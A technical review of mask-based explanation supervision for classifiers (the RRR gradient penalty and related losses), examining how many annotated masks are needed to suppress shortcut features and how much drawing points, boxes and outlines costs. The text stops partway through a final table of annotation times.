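# How much annotation mask-based explanation supervision needs, and how to reduce it

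## What the masks do in training

Explanation supervision trains a classifier on both the correct label of each example and a statement of which parts of the example the classifier should or should not use to predict it. For an image, the statement is usually a mask, a grid the same size as the image that marks each pixel as usable or not. For a text, it is a set of marked words. Other names for the practice include explanation-guided learning, machine learning from explanations and model guidance, and papers under all of these names study much the same loss functions. The aim is to stop a classifier from getting its training examples right in a way that fails on other data.

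### Shortcuts and attribution maps

Such a route depends on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites two well-known medical cases: networks that diagnosed pneumonia using hospital tags on chest X-rays, and networks that judged skin lesions by the bandage beside them. In a standard collection of film reviews, the word "spielberg" tends to appear in positive reviews because the director's films have mostly been popular, so a classifier can learn to rely on the name instead of the opinion expressed. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because the loss falls just as well when the model uses the hospital tag as when it uses the lung. A test set from the same hospital contains the same tags, so the test score doesn't reveal the problem.

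To see what a model relies on, researchers compute an attribution map, which scores each pixel or word by how much it affected the model's output. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. The larger the derivative at a pixel is in magnitude, the more a small change in that pixel's brightness would change the prediction.

Input gradients are convenient for training as well as for inspection because they are fast to compute and differentiable in the network's weights. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports that, on a laptop, each explanation of a small digit image took 0.000045 seconds, against 1.54 seconds for LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Differentiability means that gradient descent can change the explanation in the same way as it changes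 the predictions. However, input gradients describe the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. When the model is very confident, the gradient of a predicted probability can be close to zero even at pixels that matter a great deal.

### The loss

The input-gradient penalty, known as RRR after the title of the paper, adds such a map to the training objective. Take N examples with D input values each and K classes. Let yₙ be the correct class of example n, let p̂ be the predicted probabilities, and let θ be the weights of the network. Ross and colleagues minimise

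$$
L = -\sum_{n}\log \hat p_{n,y_n} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^{2}
$$

with

$$
g_{nd} = \frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}, \qquad s_n = \sum_{k}\log \hat p_{nk}
$$

The first sum in L is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The last is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Let s be the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes, and let g be the derivative of s with respect to each input value. The middle sum, which is new, adds up the squares of g wherever A equals 1, and λ₁ scales this sum.

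A is the irrelevance mask, with a 1 at every input value the model should ignore. Its complement, M = 1 − A, is the relevance mask, with a 1 at every value the model may use. Papers differ in which mask they write down, and sometimes use the same letter for opposite masks. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses M to mark the object and includes the factor 1 − M in the penalty, whereas *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) writes RRR with an M that marks the values to ignore. Here, A and M always have the meanings defined above.

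The same idea needs one adjustment for text, because a word is not a number that can be changed slightly. A language model first turns each word or word fragment into a vector, called its embedding. Ghitu and colleagues therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings at the positions of the spurious words, and add the size of that gradient to the objective.

The penalty shrinks gradients where A = 1 and leaves the others alone. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients in the relevant region instead, because the gradient of a relevant input should be small when the example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be elsewhere. A logistic model, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve to obtain a probability p, illustrates the problem. The gradient of p with respect to an input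 of weight w is p(1 − p)w, which is largest in magnitude at p = 0.5, so rewarding large gradients partly rewards uncertain predictions. Rewarding attention to the object also does not prevent attention to the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues tested a reward method called HINT on pictures of clothing with a misleading grey patch. Its accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.3% for the uncorrected model and 89.4% for RRR. The same reward raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6% on a similar set of handwritten digits, so rewards can help but are unreliable.

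An unannotated example gets a row of zeros in A, so its penalty is zero and it contributes to training only through its label. This makes partial annotation possible. All examples share one set of weights, so correcting the network on masked images also changes its behaviour on unmasked ones, and Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks can be enough. If the code uses the relevance mask M instead, a missing mask must default to all ones, because zeros would mark the entire image as irrelevant and penalise every gradient in it.

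### One example by hand

A logistic model with two classes is small enough to follow the arithmetic. Let p be the probability it gives to the correct class, and let w be the weight on a shortcut feature x that the mask marks as irrelevant. The derivative of log p with respect to x is (1 − p)w, and that of log(1 − p) is −pw. Their sum, the quantity inside the penalty, is

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = (1-2p)\,w
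$$

With p = 0.9 and w = 2, this gives −1.6, whose square is 2.56. The cross-entropy of the same example is −log 0.9, or 0.105. A λ₁ of about 0.04 makes the two terms equal.

Suppose further that x = 1 in this example. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, of which the shortcut supplies 2.00 and all the genuine evidence together 0.20, so the model's correct prediction rests almost entirely on the shortcut. Cross-entropy alone would raise w further, with a gradient of magnitude 0.10. The penalty at this λ₁ pushes w down with a gradient of magnitude about 0.15, so w falls. If w fell to zero and nothing else changed, p would drop to 0.55 and the cross-entropy would rise to 0.60. The cross-entropy gradient on each remaining weight is proportional to 1 − p, which would have grown from 0.10 to 0.45, so training would push the model harder to use the genuine evidence. A penalty on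 irrelevant inputs alone can therefore improve the use of relevant ones.

The product (1 − 2p)w is zero when either w is zero or p is one half. A model can therefore satisfy the penalty without reducing w by predicting a probability of one half, and a large enough λ₁ favors that solution.

### Choosing λ₁

Practitioners normally set such a constant by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. That fails here because the validation data usually contain the shortcut too, and so favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are roughly equal. In their tests, test accuracy was also highest in this range, and setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. When λ₁ was far too high, the cross-entropy term became negligible and the model did no better than random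 guessing.

The balancing λ₁ depends on the model and the exact form of the penalty. Ross and colleagues used λ₁ = 1,000 for most experiments, compared with 0.04 in the logistic example, because their networks' squared gradients were much smaller. In the logistic example, penalising the gradient of the probability instead of the log-probabilities would reduce the squared gradient to 0.032 and raise the balancing λ₁ to about 3. A value from one paper therefore should not be reused in another implementation without checking the magnitudes.

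The balancing λ₁ also depends on the number of masks, because the penalty sums over annotated examples only, while the cross-entropy sums over all examples. If one example in a hundred has a mask and the examples are otherwise alike, the penalty is a hundred times smaller than if all had masks, so the balancing λ₁ is a hundred times larger, 4 instead of 0.04. An experiment that cuts the number of masks but keeps λ₁ fixed therefore reduces both the variety of the annotation and the strength of the penalty.

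Weight decay matters more than its place in the formula suggests. Ghitu and colleagues argue that in a strongly curved network, the gradient at a training point is a poor guide to the gradient a short distance away, so a model can have small gradients at every masked pixel and still respond to a larger change in those pixels. Heavy weight decay reduces this problem by flattening the network, but it also makes genuine features harder to learn. Their alternative penalises the largest masked gradient within a small region around each example.

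### Two test beds

Much of the evidence on annotation comes from datasets in which the experimenter planted the shortcut, and two of them recur throughout the literature.

Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST by adding a 4-by-4-pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit. In the training set, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a zero has a white square (255) and a nine has a nearly black one (30). In the test set, the shade is random. The irrelevance mask covers the square, which is 16 of the 784 pixels. Without a penalty, their network scored 99.6% on the training set and 55% on the test set. With masks, it was as accurate as the same network is on ordinary digits. Later studies repeated the comparison with other networks.

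| Study | Network | Test accuracy without masks | With the RRR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units | 55% | about 96%, as on ordinary digits |
| Friedrich and colleagues | small convolutional network | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | one hidden layer of 512 units | 63.9% (average over groups) | 92.2% (average over groups) |

The starting points differ by 24 percentage points on nominally the same task, so a gain in one row is a poor guide to the gain in another. Averages also hide the worst failures. Ghitu and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of test examples where the model does worst. It was 22.4% without masks, 85.4% with RRR, and 94.7% with the strictest version of their own penalty.

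The images in Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, look more like real photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made them by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy (weighted by the proportions of the training set) and 60.0% on the worst group. With strong weight decay alone, average accuracy fell slightly to 95.7%, while accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%.

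A harder version, Waterbirds-100, removes the exceptions. Bird and background match in every training image, so the labels alone don't determine which of the two a model should learn. Rao and colleagues used this dataset to train models for both tasks. For bird classification, they marked the inside of a box around the bird as relevant; for background classification, they marked the outside. With boxes on 1% of the training images, their best-performing loss raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1% for birds and from 56.6% to 62.8% for backgrounds. Because the images were the same for both tasks, only the masks identified which feature was the shortcut.

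Experimenters don't have to make masks for either dataset. The program that pastes the grey square can record its position, and the bird photographs already had outlines, which Sagawa and colleagues used to cut the birds out. Results on these datasets therefore show the effect of a given number or quality of masks, but not how much labour it would take to make masks for a new collection.

### Scoring the map and scoring the behaviour

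Besides accuracy, many studies report how well the attribution map agrees with the mask. Rao and colleagues use the energy-based pointing game, or EPG score. With a⁺ for the positive part of the attribution at each pixel,

$$
\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,a^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} a^{+}_{hw}}
$$

EPG is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the relevance mask. If the positive scores add up to 3 inside the mask and 1 outside, EPG is 0.75. A map with the same positive score everywhere gets an EPG equal to the proportion of the image that the mask covers. Such a map therefore scores higher with a loose box than with a tight outline, so EPG values for different kinds of mask are not directly comparable. EPG also ignores negative attribution, so it doesn't show when the background counts strongly against a class.

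A more serious problem is that a model's explanations can improve without the model itself improving. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the decoy square different attribution methods highlighted. After RRR training, the figure fell from 23.1% to zero for input gradients, the method the penalty had acted on. For LIME, which was not used in training, it fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. On real skin-lesion photographs, where coloured patches are the known shortcut, the input-gradient figure halved but test accuracy did not improve.

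The most recent test, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), separates the two effects more sharply. It placed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. Losses that act on the attribution map, including one that penalises attribution outside the object much as RRR does, raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy under a randomised shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Using the same masks to cut out the object and training on that view as well raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, mainly where the shortcut could be separated from the object in space.

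The test uses synthetic images and a fixed set of objectives, so it does not overturn the large recoveries on Decoy MNIST. It does mean that claims about how few or how rough the masks can be should rest on accuracy on images where the shortcut misleads the model, with EPG as supporting evidence. It also suggests that if the gradient penalty works poorly, the same masks can still be useful in another training method.

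### Two ways for a mask to be wrong

The loss treats the mask A as correct, but an annotator can make two kinds of error. A missed shortcut leaves shortcut pixels or words unpenalised, because A is 0 where it should be 1. Penalised evidence is real evidence for the label that the annotator marked as irrelevant, so A is 1 where it should be 0.

The logistic model shows why they differ. Suppose the shortcut occupies two pixels that always have the same value, each with weight 1, and the mask covers one of them. Training can move the whole weight of 2 to the uncovered pixel, where it isn't penalized. Every prediction then stays the same, so the mask neither helps nor harms. If the mask instead covers a pixel of genuine evidence, the penalty reduces a weight that the model needs, and accuracy can end up lower than it would be without any mask. Ross and colleagues had imprecise masks in mind when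 they chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked inputs. With a soft penalty, genuine evidence under a faulty mask remains available, and the model can keep using it if that lowers the cross-entropy enough.

The more likely error depends on what the annotator draws. Someone who outlines the shortcut, such as the patch beside a lesion, produces A directly, but the model can still use anything the annotator misses. Friedrich and colleagues found this with the skin-lesion images, where a model trained to ignore the coloured patches attended to dark corners that nobody had marked. Someone who outlines the object produces M, which marks everything outside the outline as irrelevant, including shortcuts nobody has thought of. But an outline drawn too tightly penalises the model for using evidence at the edge of the object, and one drawn too loosely lets it use background.

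### What there is to save

The cost of the annotation follows from all this in a simple way. If n is the number of annotations, c the cost of each in time or money, and F any fixed cost of a rule or tool that helps to produce them, then

$$
\text{total cost} = n \times c + F
$$

Drawing every mask by hand has an F near zero and a large c. Using fewer masks reduces n, and accepting rougher outlines or asking the annotator an easier question reduces c. A segmentation model or a written rule adds to F but reduces c to some smaller c′. For masks of equal quality, the total is then lower than for drawing by hand once n exceeds F / (c − c′).

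## How many annotated examples are needed

Published counts of the masks needed range from five to 1,500. The studies used different networks and losses, and they fed the annotated examples into training in different ways. Some counted the masks needed to change the attribution map and others counted those needed to improve accuracy, so the counts don't all measure the same thing.

### Fifty masks or a thousand

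Ross and colleagues tested how many masks were needed on Toy Color, a small artificial dataset of 5 by 5 pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ in colour. In class 2, neither is true, so either rule alone classifies every image correctly. A network trained with labels alone learned the corner rule every time, whatever its random starting weights. To make it learn the top-row rule instead, Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant in some of the images and varied the number of images they marked.

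Switching the rule took on the order of 1,000 masks (5% of the data), but 50 masks (0.2%) were enough to switch it consistently when every batch included annotated examples.

Ross and colleagues report this difference without explaining it, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason. A network trains on one small batch of examples at a time, and the penalty acts only in batches that contain a mask. With k masks among N images and random batches of B images, the average number of masks in a batch is

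$$
m = \frac{kB}{N}
$$

and the share of batches without any mask is about e⁻ᵐ. Toy Color had about 20,000 images, and the batches held 256.

| Masks | Make-up of the batches | Masks per batch | Batches without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | random | 12.8 on average | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | random | 0.64 on average | about 53% |
| 50 | annotated examples always included | at least 1 | none |

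With 50 masks in random batches, about half of all updates use only the cross-entropy because their batches contain no mask, and these updates strengthen the corner rule again. About 3N/B masks, or roughly 230 here, would be needed for 95% of random batches to contain at least one.

Reusing a small set of masks in every batch takes more computing time but no more of the annotators' time, so it is worth trying before drawing more masks. If each batch held 13 annotated images, about as many as random batches would contain with 1,000 masks, each of the 50 annotated images would recur about 20 times in one pass through the data.

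A larger λ₁ can partly substitute for more masks. On average, the penalty from 50 masks at a λ₁ of 20,000 is as strong as the penalty from 1,000 masks at a λ₁ of 1,000. But with only 50 masks, the penalty is absent from half the batches and very large in the others. Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments, also divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients, so a gradient twenty times larger does not produce a step twenty times larger.

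Raising λ₁ when only a handful of images have masks has another weakness. In the logistic example, a model could satisfy the penalty by predicting a probability of one half. If all 20,000 images have masks, predicting one half for every image raises the average cross-entropy to 0.69. If only 50 have masks, a flexible network could in principle predict one half for just those 50, adding less than 0.002 to the average, and keep using the shortcut on the rest. Comparing the model's confidence on annotated and unannotated training images would reveal this.

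The change from one rule to the other is also gradual. For 1,000 test images, Ross and colleagues measured what fraction of the largest input gradients lay in the corners and what fraction lay in the middle of the top row. These fractions almost always added up to 1, so the network was sensitive to little else. As λ₁ and the number of masks rose, the largest gradients moved from the corners to the top row, but over a wide range of settings the network combined the two rules. If annotation stops in that range, the model still depends partly on the shortcut. Ordinary test images won't reveal the problem, because both rules give the same answer on them.

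### A few dozen masks on Decoy MNIST

Friedrich and colleagues varied the number of masks for six methods on Decoy MNIST and its clothing counterpart. Four of the methods, including RRR, penalise attribution on the grey square but differ in how they compute attribution. HINT rewards attribution on the object. CounterExamples adds to the training set a copy of each annotated image in which random values replace the square. For each count k, Friedrich and colleagues drew k masks at random from the 60,000 training images before training and averaged the results over five runs.

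Accuracy rose with the number of masks for all six methods. RRR needed only a few dozen to overcome the shortcut, less than 0.1% of the images, whereas CounterExamples needed considerably more. This difference is expected, because with 36 masks CounterExamples adds only 36 corrected images to 60,000 in which the shortcut still works, so they contribute almost nothing to the cross-entropy. With a penalty, λ₁ can be raised to give each mask more influence. CounterExamples also allows many differently randomised copies of each annotated image, and adding these would probably narrow the gap.

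The batches in this experiment also held 256 images. If they were random, the 36 masks averaged 0.15 per batch, and about 86% of batches had none. RRR worked anyway, so including masks in every batch isn't always necessary. It may matter more on Toy Color because the rule the network has to adopt there is harder to learn. As Ross and colleagues point out, four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can all differ in 24 ways.

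The count may not fully carry over to real datasets. Friedrich and colleagues chose λ₁ for each method by its accuracy on the test images, where the shortcut misleads, and this is rarely possible with a real dataset. Tuning on the test images probably gave RRR only a small advantage, because its accuracy was the most stable across values of λ₁ from 0.01 to 1,000,000.

They also ran a control in which every mask was empty, which should leave accuracy unchanged. Under RRR, accuracy changed by only 1.0 point on digits and 1.3 on clothing, well within the variation between runs. Under CDEP, a penalty based on how much a marked region contributes to each layer of the network, accuracy rose by 3.5 and 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 8.7. Gains of a few points with the fewest annotated examples are therefore weak evidence that the masks had any effect.

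Decoy MNIST is easy enough that a network can sometimes overcome the shortcut without human masks. Ross and colleagues trained a network on labels alone, marked the input values with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained a new network with those automatic marks. One round restored accuracy to its level on ordinary digits. The procedure does not identify which features are shortcuts, so a person must judge which of the resulting networks is right, and by the last round some networks had begun to use the squares again. Still, its success suggests that "a few dozen" applies to an unusually favourable case, in which the shortcut is compact and never overlaps with the evidence.

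### Photographs and pretrained networks

Studies on photographs usually take a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and train it further on the new task. Rao and colleagues did this with PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. They used boxes around the objects as masks and compared annotating 1%, 10% and 100% of the training images. Their main loss, the Energy loss, is the negative of the EPG score, so training directly increases the share of attribution inside the box.

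With boxes on 1% of the images (25 photographs), EPG rose by up to 23.0 points. The F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one measure of classification, fell by only 0.3 points. Annotating 10% of the images gave results very similar to full annotation. These figures are for B-cos networks, whose design makes the attribution map an exact summary of the network's computation.

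Intersection over union (IoU), measured on the same maps, changed much less than EPG. IoU is the overlap between the box and the region the map highlights, divided by the total area the two cover. With 25 boxes, IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5. A few boxes were enough to concentrate attribution inside the object's box but not to spread it over the whole box. A good classifier does not need to use the whole box, so the EPG result is more relevant.

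When boxes were scarce, Rao and colleagues multiplied the weight of the Energy loss by 100, from between 0.0005 and 0.005 to between 0.05 and 0.5, to keep it comparable to the classification loss. Their batches held 64 images, so 1% annotation again gives an average of 0.64 annotated images per batch. If batches were drawn at random, about half would have had no annotated images, as with 50 masks on Toy Color, but here the larger weight was enough to make the small number of boxes work. They list one set of raised weights for scarce annotation and don't give separate values for 10%. If they used the same weights at 10%, the guidance was about ten times stronger on average than with full annotation, which may have helped 10% come so close to the full-annotation results.

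A small training set in which every image has a mask avoids empty batches. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) took three images from each of 500 ImageNet classes, 1,500 in all, and used another 414 for validation. They fine-tuned seven vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches. Their loss strongly penalizes attribution on the background, weakly rewards it on the object, and raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts.

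Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which varies the background, rotation and viewpoint. It fell by 0.8 points on the ImageNet validation images. Automatically generated masks worked about as well as human ones.

Chefer and colleagues also applied RRR to five of the networks, using the same 1,500 images. RRR raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on ImageNet-A and 1.9 on ObjectNet, while their own loss raised it by 5.4 and 5.0 on the same five networks. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RRR, because they found its settings hard to tune and because input gradients are less stable in transformers. Still, with the same number of masks, the choice of loss changed the gain by a factor of about three.

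The other 500 classes had no masks, yet their accuracy on the shifted test sets rose by almost as much as that of the annotated classes. A network that learns to rely less on the background for some classes evidently does so for others too, so the number of masks doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of classes. The effect on individual classes varied considerably, however, and the annotated classes did better on images like those in the original training set.

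### A changed map, better accuracy, no shortcut

How many masks are enough depends on what they should achieve. The least demanding goal is for the attribution map to move away from the shortcut. A more demanding one is for accuracy to improve on images where the shortcut is misleading. The most demanding is for the model to be equally accurate whether the shortcut agrees with the label or contradicts it.

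On Decoy MNIST, a full set of masks achieves the last of these aims. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, RRR was as accurate as a network trained on digits without squares. The results on Waterbirds-100 are very different. Rao and colleagues report a 12.7-point gain in worst-group accuracy with boxes on 1% of the images (48, if the set is as large as the original Waterbirds), but that gain is for waterbirds on land. Accuracy for landbirds on water was lower and rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. If the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy, the gain was 3.2 points.

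The same number of boxes had quite different effects in other networks and at other layers. The table shows accuracy before and after training with the Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues applied to attribution at either the input pixels or the last convolutional layer.

| Network | Where the loss acts | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | input | 37.2% → 40.4% | 43.4% → 56.1% |
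| B-cos | last convolutional layer | 37.2% → 41.0% | 43.4% → 53.1% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | input | 39.6% → 42.4% | 53.7% → 47.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | last convolutional layer | 39.6% → 56.1% | 53.7% → 60.7% |

For landbirds on water, the gain ranges from 2.8 to 16.5 points. In one case, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by 5.8 points. These are averages of four runs that used only two random selections of annotated images, and the standard deviations reach 7 points, so small differences between the rows mean little. The difference between the two layers of the ordinary network is too large to dismiss as noise. Moving the loss to a later layer requires no extra annotation, so it is worth trying before paying for more boxes.

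All of these models still used the background. They were at least 96% accurate on birds in their usual surroundings, about 36 points or more above their accuracy on either of the other groups. There are only two classes, so a model with 40% accuracy on landbirds over water chose the class suggested by the background in 60% of those images. Rao and colleagues did not try more than 1% annotation on this dataset, so it is unknown whether more boxes would have closed the gap.

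On real data, even a complete set of masks can be insufficient. In the skin-lesion experiment, RRR did not improve accuracy even though Friedrich and colleagues supplied masks for the coloured patches throughout the training set. They also built two test sets with the same malignant images, one with benign images that had patches and the other with benign images that had none. Without RRR, accuracy was 93.0% with patches and 88.4% without. With RRR, it was 94.2% and 88.1%, so the gap grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points.

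The benign images in the two sets may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the model still treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. More masks of the same kind could not have solved this problem, since none were missing. When accuracy stays flat as masks are added, the problem is more likely to be the loss or the content of the masks than their number.

Annotators don't have to decide in advance how many examples they need. Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks on labels alone for 50 epochs, or full passes through the data, before turning on the corrections. Four of the six methods, including RRR, recovered the lost accuracy on both decoy datasets. Under RRR, accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered, and they attribute the drop to insufficient tuning. A team can therefore start with an existing model, add masks in small groups, and stop when accuracy on images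 with a misleading shortcut no longer improves. It needs some of these images for testing, and it should expect a temporary drop in accuracy when the penalty starts.

### Shortcuts that stay in one place

A shortcut that always occupies the same pixels should need fewer masks than one that moves around. In the extreme case of the logistic model, every example shares the same shortcut weight w, so one annotated example with p different from one half is enough, in principle, to drive w to zero for all of them.

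Neural networks don't have this property. The effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image, so a zero gradient at a pixel in one image does not guarantee a zero gradient at the same pixel in another. In Toy Color, for example, the shortcut is always in the four corner pixels, yet switching the rule the network used took 50 masks under the best conditions and about 1,000 under ordinary ones.

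If a shortcut moves, the masks also have to cover its positions. In Decoy MNIST, it takes 8.3 random masks on average to include all four corners, and with 24 masks the chance of missing a corner is only 0.4%. A few dozen masks therefore almost always cover every position, but they don't cover every combination of digit and corner. Each digit has its own shade of grey, and 36 random masks include only about 24 of the 40 combinations. The network has to extend the correction to the rest.

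These counts do not support the simple prediction, because the moving shortcut needed a few dozen masks and the stationary one needed at least 50. But the two experiments also differ in the network, the number of classes and the difficulty of the genuine rule. A fair test would change only whether the shortcut moves.

If a shortcut is stationary, a single drawing can serve as the mask for every image. Ross and colleagues did the equivalent with a table of numbers. They joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the class. Accuracy averaged 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. They then made a single decision, to mark those four columns as irrelevant, which gave every training example a mask. After training with these masks, accuracy was almost the same with and without the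 flower measurements.

Learning theory also suggests that the variety of the shortcut should matter more than the size of the dataset. Suppose that training chooses from H possible models one that ignores the shortcut on all k randomly selected annotated examples. A standard result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model uses the shortcut on no more than a fraction ε of new examples, provided that

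$$
k \ge \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}
$$

For a neural network, H is too large for this condition to give a usable count, and the condition assumes that training satisfies the penalty exactly. But it does not depend on the number of unannotated examples, which is why a percentage such as "1% of the data" is a poor guide for a dataset of another size. One per cent was 25 images in PASCAL VOC, but it would be 600 in Decoy MNIST, where a few dozen were enough. Dataset size matters mainly because a fixed number of masks becomes rarer in random batches as the dataset grows.

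### Masks in place of labels

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples that a model needs. Ross and colleagues tested this on Toy Color by training on sets of different sizes, with a mask on every example and λ₁ rebalanced for each size. When the masks marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples. Without masks it needed almost 10,000. If a label costs ℓ and a mask costs c, then 100 examples with both are cheaper than 10,000 with labels alone as long as

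$$
100(\ell + c) < 10{,}000\,\ell, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c < 99\,\ell
$$

A saving of this size is plausible for such a simple task. A classifier that adds up weighted inputs and weighted products of pairs of inputs can express the rule that the four corners match. It has 2,926 adjustable weights if it uses all 75 input values (25 pixels in three colour channels), but 91, about 32 times fewer, if it uses only the 12 values at the corners. In standard theory, the number of labels such a classifier needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. The trained network is a different kind of model, but the calculation shows how removing irrelevant inputs can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

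The saving depends on which pixels the masks exclude. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set reached a certain size, because it left the network with the harder top-row rule. The same applies whenever masks remove an easy shortcut, because the model then has to learn from genuine evidence, which may take more labelled examples. The correction can therefore fail for lack of labels even when there are plenty of masks.

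Toy Color also overstates how well the method works, because the relevant pixels are in the same positions in every image and cropping to them would have a similar effect. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) tested harder cases with small training sets. In one, a convolutional network learned to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. Each mask was a square around the part of the outline that distinguishes the two animals. To check whether the network had learned the intended rule, they tested it on plain triangles and circles.

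They compared training on labels alone, the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and their own two-stage method. This method alternates between an update on the labels and an update that makes the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the masked image. The second update changes only one added layer, so it does not directly oppose the first. The table gives average accuracy over 30 networks trained on equal numbers of foxes and cats.

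| Training images | Labels only | With the Ross penalty | With the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

With the two-stage method, training on 50 images with labels and masks did about as well as training on 500 with labels alone. The 50 masks replaced about 450 labels, so masks save work if drawing one takes less work than assigning nine labels. This margin is far smaller than on Toy Color, but still useful. With the Ross penalty, the differences from label-only training range from −2.4 to +3.1 points and change sign from row to row, so the masks did not reliably replace any labels.

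Tao and Shokri blame unreliable attribution maps and conflicting gradients from the two losses. The type of network may also contribute. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a penalty on a filter's response in the background can also weaken its response to the head. The network in the Toy Color experiment had separate weights for each pixel, so it could avoid this.

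Tao and Shokri also varied the number of masks while keeping the training set the same size. They trained networks to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, using 50 images, only five of which showed upward triangles. They then tested the networks on pentagons cut from the middle of such triangles. Accuracy was 57.3% with labels alone, 61.8% with masks on the five upward triangles, and 79.9% with masks on all 50 images, so most of the gain came from the other 45 masks. With 1,000 images of foxes and cats in the same nine-to-one proportion, accuracy was 83.4% without masks and 82.5% with a mask on every image, so the masks no longer reduced the number of labels needed.

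## What one annotation costs in images and in text

The time for one annotation, c in the formula for total cost, ranges from about a second for a class label to seven minutes for a physician's outline of a heart. Most measured times come from projects that built datasets for object detection or segmentation, and they apply to explanation supervision because the drawing is the same. But those annotators marked familiar things such as dogs and bicycles, and a shortcut with a vague edge, such as the dark corners of a skin photograph, could take longer to mark.

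### Points, scribbles, boxes and outlines

The quickest way to mark an object is to click on it. In *What's the Point*, Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to point at objects in 12,031 PASCAL VOC photographs. The median time was 2.4 seconds for the first object of a class and 0.9 seconds for each additional one. A freehand scribble on one object took 10.9 seconds. Workers put 7.2% of points and 6.3% of scribbled pixels on the wrong class.

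A box can serve as a relevance mask without further processing, but a point or a scribble can't, because it shows where an object is but not where it ends. Annotators usually draw a box by dragging from one corner to the opposite corner and then adjusting the sides. This is slow because the corners usually lie off the object, so the annotator has to imagine where its top and left edges would meet. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, asked workers to click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead. Each box took 7.0 seconds, with about 2.5 seconds for the first click, including the search for the object, and about 1.5 seconds for each of the others. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a much larger project, reports a similar average of 7.4 seconds per box, and annotators drew 90% of its boxes this way.

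The boxes that took less time to make and the boxes that experts had originally drawn both had an average overlap (IoU) of 88% with boxes fitted to expert outlines. Object detectors trained on either set were equally accurate.

The usual reference for full outlines is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) report in *Microsoft COCO* that workers needed over 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or about 79 seconds each. The usual reference for dragged boxes is *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, in which Su, Deng and Fei-Fei (2012) timed workers on ImageNet photographs.

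| Annotation | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | 1 s per class | earlier estimate used by Bearman and colleagues |
| Point | 2.4 s for the first object, 0.9 s for others | Bearman and colleagues |
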